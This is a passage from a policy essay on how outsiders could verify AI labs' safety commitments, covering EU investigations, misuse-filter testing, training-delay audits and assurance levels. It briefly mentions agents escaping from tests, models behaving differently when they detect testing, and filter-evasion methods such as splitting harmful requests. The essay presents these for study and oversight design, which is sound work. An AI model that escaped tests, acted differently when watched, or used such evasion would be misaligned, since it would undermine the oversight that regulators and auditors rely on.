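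The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Its powers to demand documents and evaluate models would let it check the companies' accounts directly. But the companies may be able to invoke an exemption in the AI Act for some research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If those lawyers are right, the Commission, which has the strongest right of any regulator to inspect models on sale, could be unable to inspect the experiments where these failures occurred.

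## Which ways of checking carry over to lab commitments, and which do not?

A regulator that could inspect those experiments would still have to decide whether the company had kept its promises. It could borrow some methods from the court orders, because most lab commitments resemble a remedy that someone has already tried to check.

| Lab commitment | Closest remedy | Method to borrow |
|---|---|---|
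| A safeguard works | Audience targets for Meta's housing ads | Measure a rate against a fixed limit |
| The company doesn't train on certain data | FTC deletion orders | Search a sealed training log and rerun parts of it |
| A change will happen by a given date | Meta's teen-safety judgment of 2026 | Test accounts for what users see, an auditor for the rest |
| Training stays under a limit or starts late | Inspection of code and systems in the antitrust cases | Read the company's own records on site |
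| The remaining risk is acceptable | None | Outside review of the argument |

### Where the matches break down

Meta's housing targets are a good model for a promise that a safeguard works, because both can be stated as a rate with a limit. But while Meta has a list of every housing ad it ran, a laboratory can't list every attempt to misuse its model, because it fails to notice some of them, and those matter most. Hardly anyone tries to make a housing ad's audience more lopsided, either, while many people try to get past a misuse filter. If one of them publishes a trick that works, the failure rate can rise overnight without any change to the filter.

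A promise not to train on certain data, such as customers' conversations, has the same weakness as a deletion order, because tests on a finished model rarely prove anything. But it is easier to check in one respect. A company that makes a promise about future models can keep good records from the start, while a deletion order arrives after training, when the records may be poor. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log of everything an AI company's chips do, including whether each customer's request later feeds into training. Text would still count as used in training if the company paraphrased it first. This is sensible because paraphrasing would defeat both a search for exact copies and any random string a customer had planted as a canary.

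Outsiders can easily check some dated changes. Under Meta's teen-safety settlement, users under 18 lose access to filters that imitate cosmetic surgery (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*), and a researcher with a test account can see whether the filters are gone. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a risk report on time, but not whether the report is complete. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outsiders also can't open test accounts to check models that only employees use. And a laboratory can usually postpone its own deadline, which Meta can't do without going back to court.

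The closest precedent for checking limits on training is the technical committee in the Google search case, which can read code and use employees' systems. That access shows how a system works now. But a limit on training concerns how much computing has taken place on any chips the company owns or rents, so the checker mostly needs complete records of that computing.

Anthropic, for example, will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland reports that waiting this long throughout a period of rapid automation would delay two milestones in the automation of work by medians of about two and four weeks. Dean and Larsen's log would record which AI agent started each research job, so a checker could search for jobs that the new model launched during the 14 days. The search would miss an experiment that a researcher entered by hand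 after asking the model for ideas, unless the log also included the conversation.

Choosing what to limit is as hard for lab commitments as it was for housing ads. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A few weeks later Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, partly because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

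An auditor could verify perfect compliance with a limit on a model's loss, even if the limit blocked a less capable model and allowed a more capable one. In Kaplan's post, which Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

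None of the remedies closely matches a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. Courts mostly ordered compliance reviews. A promise to keep risk acceptable would probably fail the New Mexico judge's test that a requirement be measurable. The FTC's first order against Facebook did leave room for judgment, and as a result PwC issued clean reports.

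Evaluators can examine a lab's argument. For its review of Anthropic's case about automated research, METR saw a draft of an internal review and non-public evidence, including the company's own tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This is closer to refereeing a scientific paper than to auditing a number. Two referees could reach different conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake that an inspector could identify.

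Test results help less with such judgments than they seem to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that one of its simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed it until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. A laboratory that stopped at 10 million could have truthfully reported that its model had failed. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve.

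### Worked example: a misuse filter

Suppose a laboratory promises that its model won't give useful help with making a biological weapon, even when someone disguises the request. An outsider could check that promise if the laboratory agreed to five things:

1. The metric is the share of harmful test requests that bring back an answer a specialist considers useful. The checker also records how many legitimate biology questions the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
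2. The sample consists of new requests that the laboratory has never seen, in several categories of disguise. They go to the version of the model that customers use.
3. The checker is an outside team with accounts that look like any customer's. The laboratory agrees in advance not to hunt for those accounts, and one team member works inside the company to confirm that the filter under test is the one in use.
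4. The threshold is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in every category, with 95% confidence.
5. A first failure gives the laboratory two weeks to repair the filter and pass a new test. After a second failure, it withdraws the model until it passes. The housing decree has a similar sequence, but at a far slower pace.

The threshold determines how many tests the team needs. If a filter fails at a rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

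(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if 300 tests produce no failures, a lab can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. A lab can automate that many requests, but 300 rewordings of one trick are closer to one independent test than to 300, and inventing 300,000 different attacks would be much harder than running them.

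A 1% failure rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. After 100 independent attempts, they would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would need 100,000 attempts for the same chance, and the laboratory should have noticed and closed the account long before then. A good test would therefore measure both the failure rate and how many attempts the laboratory allows before it reacts.

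Insisting on zero failures would be unforgiving in a long test, so the team might run 10,000 requests in each category and allow a few. Four failures or fewer would support the 1-in-1,000 threshold. These are invented results for five categories:

| Type of request | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Role-play or fiction | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 10% |
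| Less common language | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 5% |
| Coded text | 10,000 | 3 | 0.03% | 5% |
| Split into harmless-looking parts | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 70% |

If every category counts equally, the average failure rate is 0.07% and the filter passes. But most attackers in this example split up their requests, and weighting the categories by how often attackers use them raises the rate to 0.21%, twice the limit. Equal weighting was also the flaw in the housing targets, which counted a tiny ad the same as a huge campaign.

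Weighting by real use would fix the average, but nobody knows the figures in the last column. The laboratory can estimate them only from the attacks it caught, which leaves out successful ones. A separate limit on failures for each category avoids this problem, and the filter does not pass under that rule because of its 30 failures with split requests.

The checking would take fairly little time. If the filter stopped 99% of the 50,000 requests, specialists would have to read 500 answers, which would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each.

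This design works because the laboratory and the checker can agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. It does not measure how much an answer that gets past the filter would help an attacker, who still needs materials, skill and time. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from a filter's failure rate takes a further argument, which an outsider can review but not test by measurement.

### Worked example: a training delay

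Anthropic's six-week delay consists of two claims. Its next pretraining run was due to start in November 2026, and it will not start before January. A checker would want these records:

- Training plans and budgets from before the decision, with their edit histories, to establish the original date.
- Chip reservations and invoices. Cloud providers hold copies, so Anthropic couldn't quietly rewrite them.
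- A log of every computing job. For research jobs, Dean and Larsen's version would record the owner, type of chip, hours used, start and end times, code and datasets, along with links to any other jobs that the job started.
- The dates and hashes of saved checkpoints. If the January model inherited weights from an earlier run, the checkpoints should show it.
- A record of what the reserved chips did instead.
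- Minutes and messages about the decision, plus interviews with the people who made it.

A checker who suspects that the log is incomplete can compare the hours it records with the hours available on the company's chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If its logged jobs and recorded idle time add up to 32 million, the company has to account for the missing 1.6 million, almost 5% of the total.

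How a company labels its computing work is harder to check than how much computing it uses in total. A company could record the early weeks of a big run as "experiments", and even honest engineers can struggle to tell a large trial run from the real run. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects labeled as not advancing capabilities, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If mislabeled work took up 10% of that computing, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If it took up 1%, the chance would be 26%. A reader would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from its description.

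Larger loopholes remain, and Dean and Larsen worry most about computing that the company outsources and research that it misclassifies. They argue that their basic method would not stop a company determined to get around it, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Anthropic's statement of December 4, 2026 suggests that outsiders couldn't replace these records with estimates from public information. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, made the same disclosure that day and acknowledged that it hurt the company competitively, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

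Outside estimators had to redo their work after the disclosure. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov explained that he had put the initial training of Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he halved his guess of the hardware from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. For a given number of chips, an error of a factor of two means that a run estimated at three months could have taken six weeks or six months. Such estimates are therefore too imprecise to date a training run closely enough to verify the claimed six-week delay.

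Spending figures don't help much either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error applies to a company's total computing, four such runs could fit within that error.

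The delayed model is probably much larger. Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which on the same assumptions would cost about $2.1 billion, roughly a fifth of the quarter's spending. An auditor with Anthropic's internal accounts would be very unlikely to miss a run of that size, but someone who saw only total spending could miss it.

Even the meaning of "training compute" is unsettled. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that companies now use a lot of compute for synthetic data generation, distillation and later stages of training, and that regulations often leave this compute out. Anthropic clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. Its statement covers "most" of the year's models but doesn't identify them, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

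The uncertainty has legal consequences, because 10²⁶ operations is also the threshold in California's SB 53. McCandlish warned that this threshold can miss highly capable models and said it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. At either level, the company itself calculates the number that determines whether the law applies to it.

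### Objections to the comparison

No court enforces most lab commitments, and this seems to matter. In a very small test, Meta's voluntary system for job and credit ads left far more skew than its court-ordered system for housing ads. A lab can use the same measurements without a court, but the lab then decides whether to hand over unfavorable documents and what happens after a bad result.

Two proposals could partly substitute for the power to compel records. Dean and Larsen want companies to put their computing disclosures into the framework that SB 53 requires them to follow, and later into financial filings, where a false statement carries more serious liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments require audits before they buy AI systems for uses such as health and defense. Either step would give a company a reason to let auditors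 in, but auditors still could not force it to produce a record, so the objection holds on this point.

Catastrophes are too rare to measure as rates. By the same arithmetic as for the filter, three years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. But a checker can measure the safeguards against them, which fail often enough to count. The housing decree similarly relied on measuring ad audiences instead of discrimination. In both cases, the number may improve without the harm being reduced.

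Speed is a more practical concern. Guidehouse verified Meta's results every four months, and its findings on ads that ran in January 2023 appeared at the end of June. By then a laboratory could have released several new models. But the schedule could have been faster, since the calculation takes a computer almost no time. A company could rerun a 50,000-request filter test for every new model and every change to the filter. Dean and Larsen propose a computing disclosure every two weeks.

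Findings from slower checks could have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would suit a finding about a particular filter, but experts need weeks to review an argument that a new model is safe to train, and automation won't shorten that work much yet.

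Companies also object that outside access endangers trade secrets and model weights. The antitrust orders dealt with this through confidentiality agreements and limits on working for competitors. Auditors can work on the company's premises, using devices it monitors. Brundage and colleagues also describe software that lets an evaluator test a model inside protected hardware, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

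Neither worked example requires access to the model's weights. The filter test needs customer accounts and someone to confirm the version, while checking the delay requires schedules, invoices and logs. These records are commercially sensitive, but stealing them wouldn't give anyone the model. Giving evaluators employee-like access is riskier because it makes them insiders, and Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not require protection against sophisticated insiders.

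Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a checker should compare test results with samples of ordinary use and trust the test results less where the two differ.

### Proposals for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's result.

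| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Testing the model, written statements, key staff | Undisclosed training, intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs and training data, computing records, more staff | Undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
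| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if investment began soon.

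The filter test could begin at AAL-1, which lets auditors switch safety filters on and off. AAL-2 adds a check that the model under test is the one customers get. An AAL-2 auditor could also confirm from planning records that Anthropic's training run was due in November. But auditors at these two levels can't detect training that the company hides, so ruling out a secret early start requires an AAL-3 audit, which no developer can get yet.

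How much access auditors need is disputed. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only outputs will miss too much. With access to a model's internals, auditors can design stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to see whether a hidden ability comes back. Company documents and data would also help them interpret the results. The unlearning experiments support this view, because fine-tuning restored knowledge that had seemed gone when researchers only questioned the model.

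*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and examines which audits need more. Black-box access gives direct evidence about the system being audited, works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of opening up its internals. When Imana and colleagues tested Meta's ads, they found a loss of reach without any inside access, which supports this position well. They could do so because they chose their own question, and an auditor with the model's weights but a fixed checklist might have learned less.

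The main argument against audits is that a weak one can do harm. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry about auditing that becomes a "checkbox exercise", as PwC's reports on Facebook did. After an accident, a laboratory could use a clean AAL-1 report as a defense, even though the auditors had largely taken its word. The plan's requirement that auditors state the level of assurance would help if judges and journalists read that statement.

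Auditors would also be hard to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough and independence rules bar them from many of the best jobs. Google's committee has a court's backing and access comparable to AAL-3, and it still needed months to get started, so early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3 at an AI laboratory.

Outside experts such as Microsoft's technical committee and Protiviti have found real faults by running their own tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of validating the company's, and the difference between PwC's reports and Protiviti's is probably the best evidence for giving them that freedom.

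Audit contracts could also include a clause protecting employees who speak to the auditor, as Meta's teen-safety settlement does. OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October have made such a clause more valuable.

A law could remove the need for an invitation. Amodei proposes that Congress require testing by government agencies or organizations they license, along with embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Under his proposal, the government could also block a model's release or internal training if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports all of this, but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would set a numerical limit instead of requiring a judgment about acceptable risk, but auditors would face the problems of labeling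 and hidden computing described above.

Who should pay the auditor is also unsettled. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor's money to come from somewhere other than the company under audit. None of the court orders with an outside reviewer required this. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the US regulator of accounting firms.
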